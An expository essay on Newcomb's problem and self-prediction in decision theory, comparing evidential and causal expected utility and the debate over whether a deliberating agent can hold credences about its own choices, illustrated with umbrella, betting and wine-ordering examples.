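# Newcomb's Problem and Self-Prediction: Can a Deliberating Agent Treat Its Own Choice as a Fixed Forecast?

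## Choosing and forecasting: the ideas the cases need

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she does not know everything that bears on her choice. One part of it, on the border with the philosophy of action, concerns self-prediction: whether someone can hold an opinion about what she will decide while she is still deciding, and what use that opinion could be to her. The question is most pressing when somebody else has already forecast the choice and acted on the forecast. The best-known such case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and decision theorists still dispute.

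In an everyday case, Anna is deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. Her brother, who has watched her leave the house for years, puts the chance that she takes it at 80%. He is forecasting her choice from her past behavior, while she is making it. But Anna has all of her brother's evidence too. It is not obvious whether she can adopt his 80% estimate while she is still deciding, or what she should do with it if she can.

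### Options, states and expected utility

An option is an act that Anna can perform and is now choosing whether to perform, and she has two. A state is a way the world might be that she does not control and that affects the outcome. The states here are rain and no rain. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number between 0 and 1, and a utility is a number that measures how much she wants an outcome. The outcomes below come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, but the utilities in brackets are illustrative.

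| | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | very comfortable stroll (10) | miserable wet stroll (0) |
| Walk with umbrella | comfortable stroll (6) | comfortable stroll (6) |

The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by the credence in the state that yields it. If Anna's credence in rain is 0.3, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for taking it, so she should leave it at home. If her credence in rain is above 0.4, she should take it. This calculation does not use her brother's 80%, but he may still be an excellent forecaster, since Anna may be more cautious than her credences and utilities warrant.

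### Two ways to represent an act

Whether the 80% even could appear depends on what sort of thing an act is, and the two classic theories differ on this. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), took an act to be a function from states to outcomes. Going without the umbrella simply is the top row of the table: very comfortable if dry, miserable if wet. Savage's formula for the expected utility of an act f is

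U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s. The probabilities P attach to states and to sets of states. "Anna takes the umbrella" is neither, so it has no probability, high or low. The Alignment Forum essay *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* counts this as a defect, because propositions about the world then live in one domain and the agent's acts in another, where her credences do not reach.

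Savage also needed the agent to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes. One such function is the act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that nobody could choose to perform this act. In this framework, an act is purely a variable that the agent can set, and the theory does not represent her opinion about how she will set it.

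Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), made acts into propositions, things that are true or false in the same way as "it rains". What distinguishes an act is only that the agent has the power to make it true. The desirability of a proposition p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p),

where the pᵢ are the different ways in which p could be true and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p. For Anna, "I leave the umbrella" can be true with rain or without, and if her choice tells her nothing about the weather the answer is 7 again. What is new is that "I leave the umbrella" now has a probability of its own. That number is an act-credence: the agent's own credence, while she is deliberating, that she will perform a given option.

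In Jeffrey's formula, the size of an agent's act-credence cancels out unless it is zero. On the usual definition, the probability of dry weather given that Anna leaves the umbrella is P(leaves it and dry) divided by P(leaves it). If her credence that she will leave it is 0.2, this is 0.14/0.2 = 0.7. If her credence is 0.9, it is 0.63/0.9, which is also 0.7. But if she is certain that she will not leave it, her credence is zero and the division is undefined. The formula then gives no value for how desirable leaving it would be, and Jeffrey accordingly confined preferences to propositions that the agent thinks possible.

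Jeffrey's agent can therefore both treat her act as a variable and forecast it. The encyclopedia entry says she assesses her options from something like a third-person perspective, and calls this arguably a weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the philosopher Isaac Levi objected that probabilities for one's own acts have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold that they are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

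Taking an umbrella does not affect the weather, so it made no difference whether Anna used plain credences or credences given her act. In other cases, the choice between them matters. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing without studying is better than passing after studying (utility 5 against 1), and failing without studying is better than failing after studying (−2 against −8). Not studying is therefore better in every state, a relation that decision theorists call dominance, and the student concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying affects whether she passes. If she is 90% confident of passing given that she studies and 20% confident given that she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6.

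In the student's case the act is both evidence for passing and a cause of it. Newcomb's problem pulls these apart.

### Newcomb's problem

Anna now faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Some time ago, a predictor (a person or device) forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left it empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Anna knows all of this, but not which forecast the predictor made, and she wants as much money as she can get.

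| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote of "enormous confidence" in the predictor but gave no percentage. Later writers added numbers so that they could calculate. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) uses 90%, and Schwarz uses 95%. The 99% here means that the predictor correctly foresees the choices of 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

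Evidential expected utility is the value of an act computed with the probabilities of the states given that the agent does the act:

EUₑ(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(S & A).

If utility is proportional to money, Anna's two options come to

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

On evidential decision theory, Anna should maximise this quantity, so she should take one box. With these sums of money, that holds whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

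Causal expected utility uses probabilities that change only for what the act would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the idea to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972, in which he proposed replacing the probability of a state given the act with the probability of a conditional: if I were to do this, that state would obtain. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked the proposal out in print in 1978. Lewis's own version of 1981 has the simplest formula. He divided up the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, K, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she now does, and defined

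EU꜀(A) = Σ P(K) · u(K & A).

Anna has two such hypotheses to consider, that the million is in the box whatever she does and that the box is empty whatever she does. Let q be her credence that the million is there. Then

- one-boxing: q × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Two-boxing is ahead by exactly 1,000, whatever q is. This result depends on using P(K) rather than P(K | A). *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes Lewis as calling it "essential" to use the unconditional credences.

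Schwarz explains the difference through two kinds of supposing. If we suppose that Nazi Germany in fact had nuclear weapons in 1944, we combine this with our knowledge that Hitler never used any, and conclude that something must have stopped him. If we ask what would have happened had Germany acquired them, we expect that he would have used them. To calculate the evidential expected utility of taking a single box, we suppose in the first way that one takes it, and to calculate the causal expected utility, we suppose it in the second way. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws the same distinction in statistical terms. Evidential expected utility is the average utility among agents who in fact do the act, and causal expected utility is the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent do it.

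Sjölander also notices a "touch of circularity" on the evidential side that bears directly on self-prediction. The agent's act is supposed to result from a calculation that conditions on that same act, as though it had already happened. He answers that she calculates with her model of how acts and outcomes go together. The model exists before the act and helps to cause it, and the facts may later turn out to agree with the model.

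Each side has an argument that its supporters find close to decisive. One-boxers point out that they nearly always get a million while two-boxers get a thousand, and that money was the only goal. Two-boxers ask what a friend would advise if she had seen inside the closed box and wanted Anna to do well. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the closed one was full or empty, so Anna knows the advice without asking. Two-boxers add that one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them better options, not because they chose well among those options. Business-class passengers are likewise richer than other passengers, but flying business class didn't make them so. Schwarz reports no consensus after more than fifty years.

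The causal calculation didn't specify how Anna arrives at q, her credence that the million is in the box. She knows how the predictor fills the box, so q should depend on what she expects herself to do. If p is her credence that she will one-box, then q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). At p = 0.5, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. At p = 0.9, they are worth 892,000 and 893,000. Her self-forecast changes both values here, but two-boxing is always worth 1,000 more. Any other effects of self-knowledge on the problem need separate treatment.

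### Discovering a truth and making something true

The 99% is primarily an outside observer's probability. In its notation, *When to take one box, when to take two* uses one set of probabilities for this observer, who draws on the record of past predictions, and another for what the participant believes while deliberating. Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of the modern theory of credence, drew a similar distinction in a 1929 manuscript, *General Propositions and Causality*, decades before Newcomb's problem was devised. He wrote that when we deliberate and tell ourselves "if I do p, q will result", p is "something it is within our power to make true or false", rather than something whose truth we are trying to discover. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, place this passage at the start of the modern dispute.

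Ramsey concluded that one can have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p, because p is not "an intellectual problem". He allowed that a person can make an intellectual problem of her future voluntary acts, as when she wonders whether she will be able to keep something up, but only by dissociating herself from her future self.

Whether the person who is deciding can forecast her decision at all is the subject of two theses that Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes:

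- Weak thesis: a deliberating agent cannot be certain which option she will or will not take. None of her act-credences is 0 or 1.
- Strong thesis: a deliberating agent has, or should have, no act-credences at all.

Writers usually refer to the strong thesis by Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Its main defenders are Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, whose best-known arguments concern bets on one's own choice. Rabinowicz lists Jeffrey among the supporters of the weak thesis. This fits Jeffrey's theory, which gives acts probabilities but cannot evaluate an act whose probability is zero.

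Philosophers mean different things by these theses. Some versions of the weak thesis rule out certainty about one's choice, while others rule out knowledge of it or even plain belief about it. Hájek, who rejects the strong thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), takes it to say that one cannot *rationally* have such credences, which leaves open that people have them anyway. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to Rabinowicz, Levi objected to Rabinowicz's wording and described deliberating and predicting as two activities that nobody can coherently undertake together.

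Like Ramsey, Levi confined the claim to the options now before the agent. Rabinowicz describes a puzzle this creates. Yesterday Anna could use good evidence to assign a definite probability to taking her umbrella today. Today she has the same evidence and remembers how she used it, yet on the strong thesis she no longer has that probability. One possible answer is that she still has it as a believer and can switch to it when she likes, but has no access to it as someone choosing.

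If true, the theses would affect game theory as well as Anna's case. Game theorists often assume that players have common knowledge of their rationality, so each player knows that she herself is rational. If she can also work out which options are irrational, she knows that she will not take them, and the weak thesis is false. Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for correlated equilibrium, a way of solving games, assumes that players share prior probabilities over everyone's actions, including their own, which conflicts with the strong thesis. Rabinowicz doubts that most of the consequences for game theory would be serious. In one-shot games, it would usually be enough for each player to believe that the *others* are rational, though he is less sure that results like Aumann's could do without the shared priors.

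Evidential decision theory looks more exposed, since conditional probabilities given an act seem to require a probability for the act. Rabinowicz's reply is close to Ramsey's remark: the agent may have the conditional credences without having any credence about the act. But he warns that a deliberator who wants to have no opinion about her own act has to be careful about what else she believes. In Newcomb's problem, suppose Anna thinks that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, and also that 99% of *forecasts* of each kind come true. These four conditional credences together fix her credence that she will one-box. If p is that credence and q is again her credence that the predictor forecast one-boxing, then p = 0.01 + 0.98q and q = 0.01 + 0.98p, and the only solution is p = q = 0.5. Her credences about the forecast given each act, which are all that the evidential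 calculation needs, do not fix p by themselves.

### What can go wrong with a self-forecast

Suppose Anna is at the door again and tries to adopt her brother's 80% forecast as her own. People who say she shouldn't may object for quite different reasons.

She may be unable to have an 80% credence about her own act. The strong thesis implies this, at least in the versions on which she cannot have act-credences at all. The weak thesis allows 80% and would rule out her brother's figure only if it were a certainty.

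A forecast may stop being correct once the agent hears it. Her brother's figure could be accurate as long as he keeps it to himself. If he tells her, and she dislikes being predictable, the chance that she takes the umbrella may drop to 30%, which makes his forecast wrong. A forecast is stable if it remains correct once the agent knows it and responds to it. Mathematically, a stable forecast is a fixed point of her response. If r(x) is the chance that she takes the umbrella after hearing the forecast x, then x is stable when r(x) = x. This definition doesn't rule out her believing an unstable forecast, at least for a moment.

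The other complaint is that the forecast may be no reason for choosing. Anna's 80% forecast might stay correct and still be irrelevant to whether she should take the umbrella. Joyce holds roughly this view. Liu and Price report that he accepts act-credences, which Levi rejects, but thinks that a rational agent may "legitimately ignore any evidence" about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating. Liu and Price think this brings him much closer to Levi than either side supposed. Writers do not always separate the two complaints. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova introduces the crowding-out view as a claim about what evidence it is rational to take into account, and then gives Hájek's reading, on which it concerns whether one can rationally have the credences at all.

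How much a self-forecast matters depends on the problem. Anna's act-credence doesn't affect the umbrella calculation, and in Newcomb's problem it doesn't change how the options rank on either the causal or the evidential calculation. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between two cities, and Death has probably forecast his choice. Which city the causal calculation favours depends on which one he expects to choose.

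## Betting on your own choice

The best-known arguments for the strong thesis concern bets. Suppose Anna is at the door again and is certain that it will stay dry. Leaving the umbrella is worth 10 to her and taking it is worth 6. Before she has decided, her brother offers her a bet that pays out if she takes the umbrella. Spohn and Levi both argued that the price she should pay for this bet would not measure how likely she thinks she is to take the umbrella, and both used this to support the strong thesis.

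### Betting rates as a measure of credence

A bet has a price C, which the buyer pays whatever happens, and a prize S, which she receives if the proposition she bet on is true. If her credence in the proposition is P, her expected gain is P × S − C, which is zero when C/S = P. At that price she is as willing to sell the bet as to buy it, and decision theorists call the bet fair. The ratio C/S in a fair bet is her betting rate for the proposition. In an example from Rabinowicz, someone who considers 90 a fair price for a bet with a prize of 200 has a betting rate of 0.45, so we can take her credence to be 0.45.

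The method involves some idealisation even for bets on the weather. If a stranger offers Anna a bet on rain, she may suspect that he has seen a better forecast and change her credence. The theory therefore assumes that the bookmaker has no hidden motives. It also assumes that Anna's highest buying price for a bet equals her lowest selling price. Prices and prizes below are in the same units of utility as Anna's outcomes, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person.

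### Same odds, different answers

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that no adequate model of decision may contain the agent's probabilities for her own acts. One of his reasons was that an agent's credence in an act should show in her willingness to bet on the act at good enough odds, but it does not. Whether she bets depends only on her gain, the prize minus the price. She accepts the bet if the gain is large enough to make the act her best option, and otherwise declines.

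Rabinowicz's numbers fit Anna's case because taking the umbrella is worth 6 to her, 4 less than leaving it. Suppose a bet that she will take it costs 10 and pays 15. If she buys the bet and takes the umbrella, she gets 6 + 5 = 11, which beats the 10 she would get by declining the bet and leaving the umbrella, so she should buy. If the bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, buying it and taking the umbrella gets her only 6 + 2 = 8, so she should decline. Yet the price is two thirds of the prize in both cases, so if the bets were on the weather, anyone would buy both with a credence above 2/3 and neither with a credence below it.

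The mismatch is clearer at more extreme prices. Anna should turn down a bet that costs 1 and pays 4, because a gain of 3 is too small to change her mind. She should accept one that costs 95 and pays 100. If these choices reflected a credence, it would have to be at most 0.25 to explain the first and at least 0.95 to explain the second.

This reasoning works only if Anna is certain that she will take the umbrella once she has bet on it. If she buys the bet for 10 and then leaves the umbrella, she ends up with 10 − 10 = 0. She should buy only if her credence that she will take it is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the bet instead costs 1 and pays 6, the gain is still 5, but she ends up with 9 if she leaves the umbrella, so a credence above 50% is enough. The price therefore matters when she doubts that she will follow through, contrary to what Spohn wrote.

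Rabinowicz argues that Anna could not get the certainty from knowing that the umbrella is under her control, because she can be sure that her decision will be effective without being sure what she will decide. To be sure of that, she would have to be certain of her own rationality, which conflicts with the weak thesis, as it does for the players in game theory. This argument for the strong thesis would therefore rest on denying the weak one, which Rabinowicz is sure Spohn did not intend.

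He therefore rebuilds the argument without assuming certainty. Before her brother says anything, Anna thinks it unlikely that she will take the umbrella. When he offers the bet that costs 10 and pays 15, she thinks she will probably accept it and then take the umbrella, so her credence rises. But a betting rate is supposed to be a standing disposition that the offer reveals but does not change. If the offer changes her credence, the price she accepts can't measure the credence she had before.

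### Next winter's shorts

The trouble with the rebuilt argument is that it also applies to acts that Anna isn't yet deciding about. If someone offers her a large enough prize today for swimming in the sea next January, her credence that she will swim goes up too. By the same reasoning, she would have no credences about any of her future acts.

In 1977 Spohn gave the example of remarking that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took the remark to mean that he is unlikely to be in a situation where shorts would be the best choice, not to express a probability for an act. The winter would have to be unusually warm, or fashion would have to change, or someone would have to offer him 1,000 marks. He added that the remark is out of place once he has to decide what to wear. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn entertained the idea in 1978 that agents have no probabilities even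 for their future acts, but by 1999 he denied them only for present acts. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also argues that the principle is better understood as covering acts that the agent can perform now. Levi, too, limited his thesis to present options.

An agent can have good reasons to want credences about its own future acts. Rabinowicz describes a game in which the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 9. If he continues, the second player can either stop, which gives both players 0, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between 0 each and 10 each. Continuing at the start is worthwhile only if he is more than 90% confident that the game will end with 10 each, so he has to predict his own last move.

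Spohn himself pointed out that even a ban limited to credences about present acts rules out other credences too. The student in the exam example was 90% confident of passing if she studied and 20% confident if she did not. If her overall credence that she will pass is 0.55, her credence that she will study must be (0.55 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5. So if she may not have a credence about studying while she is deciding, she may not have one about passing either.

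To defend credences about future acts, Rabinowicz imagines a bet that Anna will forget as soon as she has bought it. The bet gives her no motive to swim next January, so the price she pays for it can be used to measure how likely she thinks a swim is. A defender of the strong thesis can reply that this does not help with the umbrella, because Anna has to decide about the bet and the umbrella at the same time and has no time to forget. But if she makes both decisions together, it is natural to treat them as one, as Levi's argument does.

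### Levi's four combined options

Now suppose Anna can pay C for a bet that pays S if she *leaves* the umbrella, which is the better act. She has four options.

| | Leave the umbrella | Take the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the bet | 10 + S − C | 6 − C |
| Decline the bet | 10 | 6 |

Whenever the price is below the prize, her best option is to buy the bet and leave the umbrella, and she loses nothing by doing so when the two are equal. Levi therefore put her betting rate for leaving the umbrella at 1. If betting rates are credences, she is certain that she will leave it. Levi also held the weak thesis, on which an act that she is certain not to perform isn't one of her options. Only the best acts would then ever be available, and rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. He preferred to deny that she should have credences about her options.

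Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do two things together does not mean being willing to do each on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve into the next lane and accelerate, but he won't be willing to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, Anna may be willing to leave the umbrella and pay the full value of the prize for the bet. But at that price she can at best break even on the bet, so if she has any doubt about leaving the umbrella, she should not want the bet on its own. Rabinowicz thinks her betting rate depends on what she would pay for the bet on its own.

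Levi replied in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that buying the bet and leaving the umbrella is one of the options in the table, and that an agent who has an option is sure she will carry it out if she chooses it. The motorist's doubts therefore do not apply. To consider the bet on its own, Anna would have to stop treating the umbrella as something for her to decide, and she would then be predicting rather than deliberating. Levi also said that his argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, and that he had always meant it that way. He did not claim that credences about one's options are incoherent in themselves.

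Levi seems right about what Anna should do with the four options, but this makes the resulting betting rate hard to see as a credence. Rabinowicz notes that if two acts are equally good, the same reasoning gives each a betting rate of 1, although nobody can coherently be certain of both. Levi answered that no rational agent would pay the full prize for both bets, and that a tie leaves the price of each undetermined. But Rabinowicz allowed his agent only one of the two bets, and a table like Anna's justifies paying any price up to the prize for either bet alone.

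Anna should also be willing to pay a high price for a bet on the *worse* act. If the prize is 100, she should be willing to pay anything below 96 for a bet on taking the umbrella, since she would then take it and come out ahead. She should be willing to sell a bet on leaving the umbrella, with the same prize, for as little as 5, because she can then take the umbrella, keep the 5 and have 11 in all. But she would also pay up to 100 to buy that bet. No single price is fair in the sense defined above, so Spohn's conclusion that she has no betting rate looks more accurate than Levi's that it is 1. These prices depend on what she can make true and how much she minds doing it, and we can calculate them all without knowing what she expects to do.

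### Ramsey's gambles

Ramsey's theory of credence leads to the same conclusion by a more general argument. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he proposed to measure a belief by how far the person is prepared to act on it. He thought of ordinary acts as gambles, writing that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". When we go to the station, for example, we bet that a train will run. A gamble yields one good if a proposition is true and another if it is false. If a person's preferences among such gambles are coherent, they determine both her credences and her utilities.

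Liu and Price ask what it would take for this theory to give an agent a credence about whether she will accept a gamble she now faces. She would need to consider a second gamble whose result depends on whether she accepts the first. Leaving the umbrella is a gamble on the weather. Suppose today Anna's credence in rain is 0.3, so leaving the umbrella is worth 7 and taking it is worth 6. Her brother offers her a side bet that pays 5 if she leaves it and 2 if she takes it.

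| | Accept the side bet | Decline the side bet |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 |
| Take the umbrella | 6 + 2 = 8 | 6 |

Anna's credence in rain affects the top row, but any credence she has that she will leave the umbrella does not affect any of the four figures. The side bet only adds a fixed prize to each act. Her brother may learn from her choice what she prefers, but not how likely she thought she was to leave the umbrella.

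Liu and Price compare Ramsey's agent to someone in front of a bank of switches, each of which she can set on or off. An observer can infer her credences about the world from the pattern of settings. But he cannot infer a credence about how she will set one of the switches, because the settings are his data. He knows nothing about her credences until she has set the switches, and by then she is no longer uncertain about how they are set.

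They take this to show that deliberation crowds out prediction of present acts *within Ramsey's model*. It is easy to build a model in which it doesn't. Their example is an agent whose digital assistant estimates what he will do from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If we use the agent's own credences where he has them and the assistant's where he doesn't, the combined system has a credence for every act he is considering. Someone could object that the assistant's credences aren't the agent's, but that dispute is partly about what we want to call an agent. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) make a similar point about the word "credence", and think it more interesting to find out what distinguishes a deliberating agent than to settle how to use the word.

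### A bet on falling asleep

Critics of the betting arguments mostly accept that Anna has no betting rate for her options, but deny that she therefore has no credence in them. Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, points out that bets can disturb what they are supposed to measure even when no choice is involved. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he had a bet that paid a million dollars for falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he can picture himself awake at five in the morning, pounding the pillow. He has a credence about falling asleep when there is no bet, but the bet is a bad way to measure it because it would change it.

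Hájek also doubts that Levi consistently treated credences as betting rates. A well-known argument for the standard rule of updating credences on new evidence is that anyone who breaks the rule will accept a series of bets, each of which she considers fair, that together guarantee a loss. Levi rejected the argument because he thought such a person would see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets. But if she refused them, her betting behaviour would no longer match her credences.

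Rabinowicz agrees that we should give up equating the two, but he tries to keep some link between them. He imagines a *betting commitment*. Anna agrees to a price and a prize for a bet on taking the umbrella, and undertakes to be either the buyer or the seller, whichever the other party requires. She has no idea which it will be. The agreement gives her no extra motive to take the umbrella, since she might be the seller, and none to leave it, since she might be the buyer. (Presumably she must not find out until she has acted.)

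If her credence that she will take the umbrella is P, buying is worth P × S − C to her and selling is worth the negative of that, C − P × S. Suppose P is 0.2 and the prize is 10. At a price of 3, buying is worth −1 and selling is worth 1. At a price of 1, buying is worth 1 and selling is worth −1. Both are worth 0 only at a price of 2. Rabinowicz borrows a rule from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin for choosing without definite probabilities, which selects the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Declining the commitment is worth 0, so Anna should accept it only if neither side of the bet has a negative value. This happens only when C/S = P, so we can infer her credence from the acceptable price.

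The proposal depends on the rule, and Rabinowicz notes that Levi's own rule for such choices would require Anna to decline. Her ignorance also has to be complete. If she thinks it even slightly more likely that she will be the buyer, she has a motive to take the umbrella, and the commitment starts to change her credence as an ordinary bet would. Rabinowicz concedes that nobody is likely to measure act-credences this way, but he takes the example to show that an act-credence can, at least in principle, be connected with a disposition to bet.

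The betting arguments therefore show that act-credences are difficult to measure, not that they are incoherent. Joyce, as quoted by Liu and Price, drew the same conclusion from the failure of ordinary wagers. The arguments show more than this only if credences are defined, as Ramsey defined them, by their role in choices among gambles. On that definition, Anna can't have a credence that the gambles fail to reveal. But anyone who accepts it must also account for Hájek's sleeper, who seems to have a credence before anyone offers him the million.

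### What an act-credence is for

Spohn also had an argument that does not depend on bets, and he told Rabinowicz that he thought it was what made the strong thesis so plausible. To decide, Anna needs to know what each act would lead to and how much she would like the results, but not how probable each act is. As Spohn put it, an agent "chooses the act he likes most – be its probability as it may". No one could infer these probabilities from her choices or preferences either. A model of decision is meant to capture the beliefs and desires that show up in choices and preferences, so Spohn concluded that there is no sense in including the probabilities of acts.

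Rabinowicz replies that act-credences do no harm, so he sees no clear reason why Anna should lose the ones she had yesterday. They may even help her direct her attention. If an option looks unattractive at first and she thinks she is unlikely to choose it, she can sensibly spend less time on it. Someone choosing from a long menu doesn't weigh up every dish. Rabinowicz adds that changes in act-credences can explain why some deliberations fail to settle, as in Death in Damascus.

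Spohn replied, in a comment that Rabinowicz prints, that these uses belong to a theory of the *process* of deliberation. He thought decision theory entirely inadequate for that task and knew of no adequate theory. This is a fair description of the simple theory he was defending, in which the agent compares expected utilities once and picks the option with the highest. It is a less persuasive reason to think that Anna has no act-credences, since she might have them and use them for something else. Edward Elliott, whom Hájek quotes in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, observes that Savage's theory has no use for utilities of events either. Anna can still prefer a dry day to a wet one, though she can't change the weather and the preference plays no part in her choice.

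In his 2007 reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi allowed that an agent could have credences about her options while deliberating. He called them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned" and insisted only that she must not use them to calculate expected utilities. On that view, Anna can be 80% confident at the door that she will take the umbrella, as long as she doesn't use the 80% to work out what the umbrella, or her brother's bet, is worth to her.

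## Red wine or white: what you may believe about a choice you are making

Anna is in a restaurant, choosing between red and white wine, and nobody is offering her a bet. She knows from past dinners that she picks red about two times in three. On the strong thesis, she may not have any credence that she will pick red tonight, even 2/3, until she has chosen. The wine case comes from *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, where Hájek looks for an argument that would support the thesis even if credences are not betting rates.

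### Rules with nothing to rule out

One candidate is the argument behind Levi's worry that rules of choice, such as "maximise expected utility", would never exclude anything. Levi calls an option admissible if the rules permit it, and calls something a serious possibility if the agent's full beliefs do not exclude it. In Hájek's reconstruction, applied to Anna, the argument goes roughly like this:

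1. In some choices, the rules exclude an available option. Suppose Anna's is one of them: red is better, so white is inadmissible.
2. Suppose also that she is rational and has credences about which wine she will pick.
3. She must then be certain that she will choose rationally.
4. So it is not a serious possibility for her that she picks white.
5. By the weak thesis, an option is available only if choosing it is a serious possibility. So white is not available.
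6. Only red is available, and the rules exclude nothing. This contradicts the first step.

Levi avoids the contradiction by denying that she should have the credences.

The argument depends on bets more than it appears to. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi derives Anna's certainty that she will choose rationally from her betting rate of 1 for the best option. He insists that the fair price is the whole prize, not the prize less some infinitesimal amount. He needs this because, on his version of the weak thesis, something can have probability zero and still be a serious possibility. For example, the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair coin tosses could fail to converge to one half, although the probability of that is zero. Without the betting rate, Anna's certainty needs another source, presumably her knowledge that she is rational.

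Hájek replies that a rational agent need not be so smug. Anna's evidence that she is rational is inductive and could mislead her. Even if she is certain she is rational now, she might slip when the waiter comes. If she assigns even 1% credence to ordering the worse wine by mistake, white is still a serious possibility and Levi's argument fails.

Suppose Levi restricts the argument to agents who have no such doubts. Anna could then be certain that she will pick the better wine without knowing which one it is. Until she has thought about the food and the price, both wines are serious possibilities. An ideal agent might see the answer immediately, but she would have nothing to deliberate about. Hájek says that the slogan should then be "rationality crowds out deliberation". This is probably his most damaging reply, because Levi's argument fails even if Anna has the certainty it requires. Levi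 could say that he means the beliefs Anna is *committed* to, whether or not she has worked them out. But if she finds out what she is committed to by deliberating, it is hard to see how the commitment could prevent her from deliberating.

Hájek's reply about ties is weaker. If the two wines are equally good, both are admissible, but Anna still has a real choice. She might toss a fair coin, and then she should have a credence of 1/2 in choosing each. Vavova objects that the coin case does not involve deliberation. The rules also exclude nothing when there is a tie, which is all that Levi meant by calling them empty. But ties show that the argument cannot establish the strong thesis for every choice, since it begins with a choice in which one option is worse.

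The remaining reply concerns the word "available". We would normally say that white is available to Anna if she can order it, and she can order it even if she is certain that she won't. In Hájek's restaurant she could also order a shot of petrol. Levi must mean that an option is available only if choosing it is compatible with what she fully believes. In that sense, white stops being available once she has settled on red. Hájek thinks the rules are still useful in that case, because Anna can use them to confirm that red was the better choice.

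If an agent can be certain what she will choose and still have a choice to make, the weak thesis is also in doubt. Hieronymi (2026) argues in *Prediction and Decision* that this is possible, distinguishing outcomes that are certain from outcomes that are impervious to our decisions. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness, whatever he does. The outcome is uncertain, but he has nothing to decide. Someone else may be certain that he will marry his partner because he is certain how he will decide. The marriage still depends on his decision, and it would be unreasonable of him not to decide.

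An opponent will say that this man is certain only because he has already decided. Hieronymi therefore describes a person who is thinking about adopting a child. A close friend is confident that he will, and he believes her. But he has not decided, because he does not yet see the reasons as she expects him to. As he comes to see them that way, he trusts her prediction more, and he doesn't have to suspend that trust to decide. The example is more persuasive about confidence than about certainty, because a defender of the weak thesis could say that trusting a friend usually leaves a little room for doubt, which is all the thesis requires.

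### The cost of having no credence

Hájek also argues directly for act-credences. Anna is uncertain which wine she will order, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty, so the natural starting point is that she may assign a probability to ordering each one.

The strong thesis also conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for changing credences. When an agent learns E and nothing more, her new credence in any proposition X should be her old credence in X given E. Suppose Anna had a credence of 2/3 in red on her way to the restaurant. On the strong thesis, that credence disappears when she starts to deliberate, and a credence near 1 or 0 appears when she stops, but neither change follows the rule. The thesis conflicts with the Reflection Principle too, which requires her current credence to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely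 she thinks each is. If she knows that she will have no credence in red at seven o'clock, she has no credences for that time to average.

People also seem able to compare the probabilities of their own options. Anna can judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and that either is more likely than the petrol. In Hájek's other example, someone has spent weeks choosing between job offers from two universities when the dean of one adds $10,000 to the salary. She naturally becomes more confident that she will go there, although she is still deciding.

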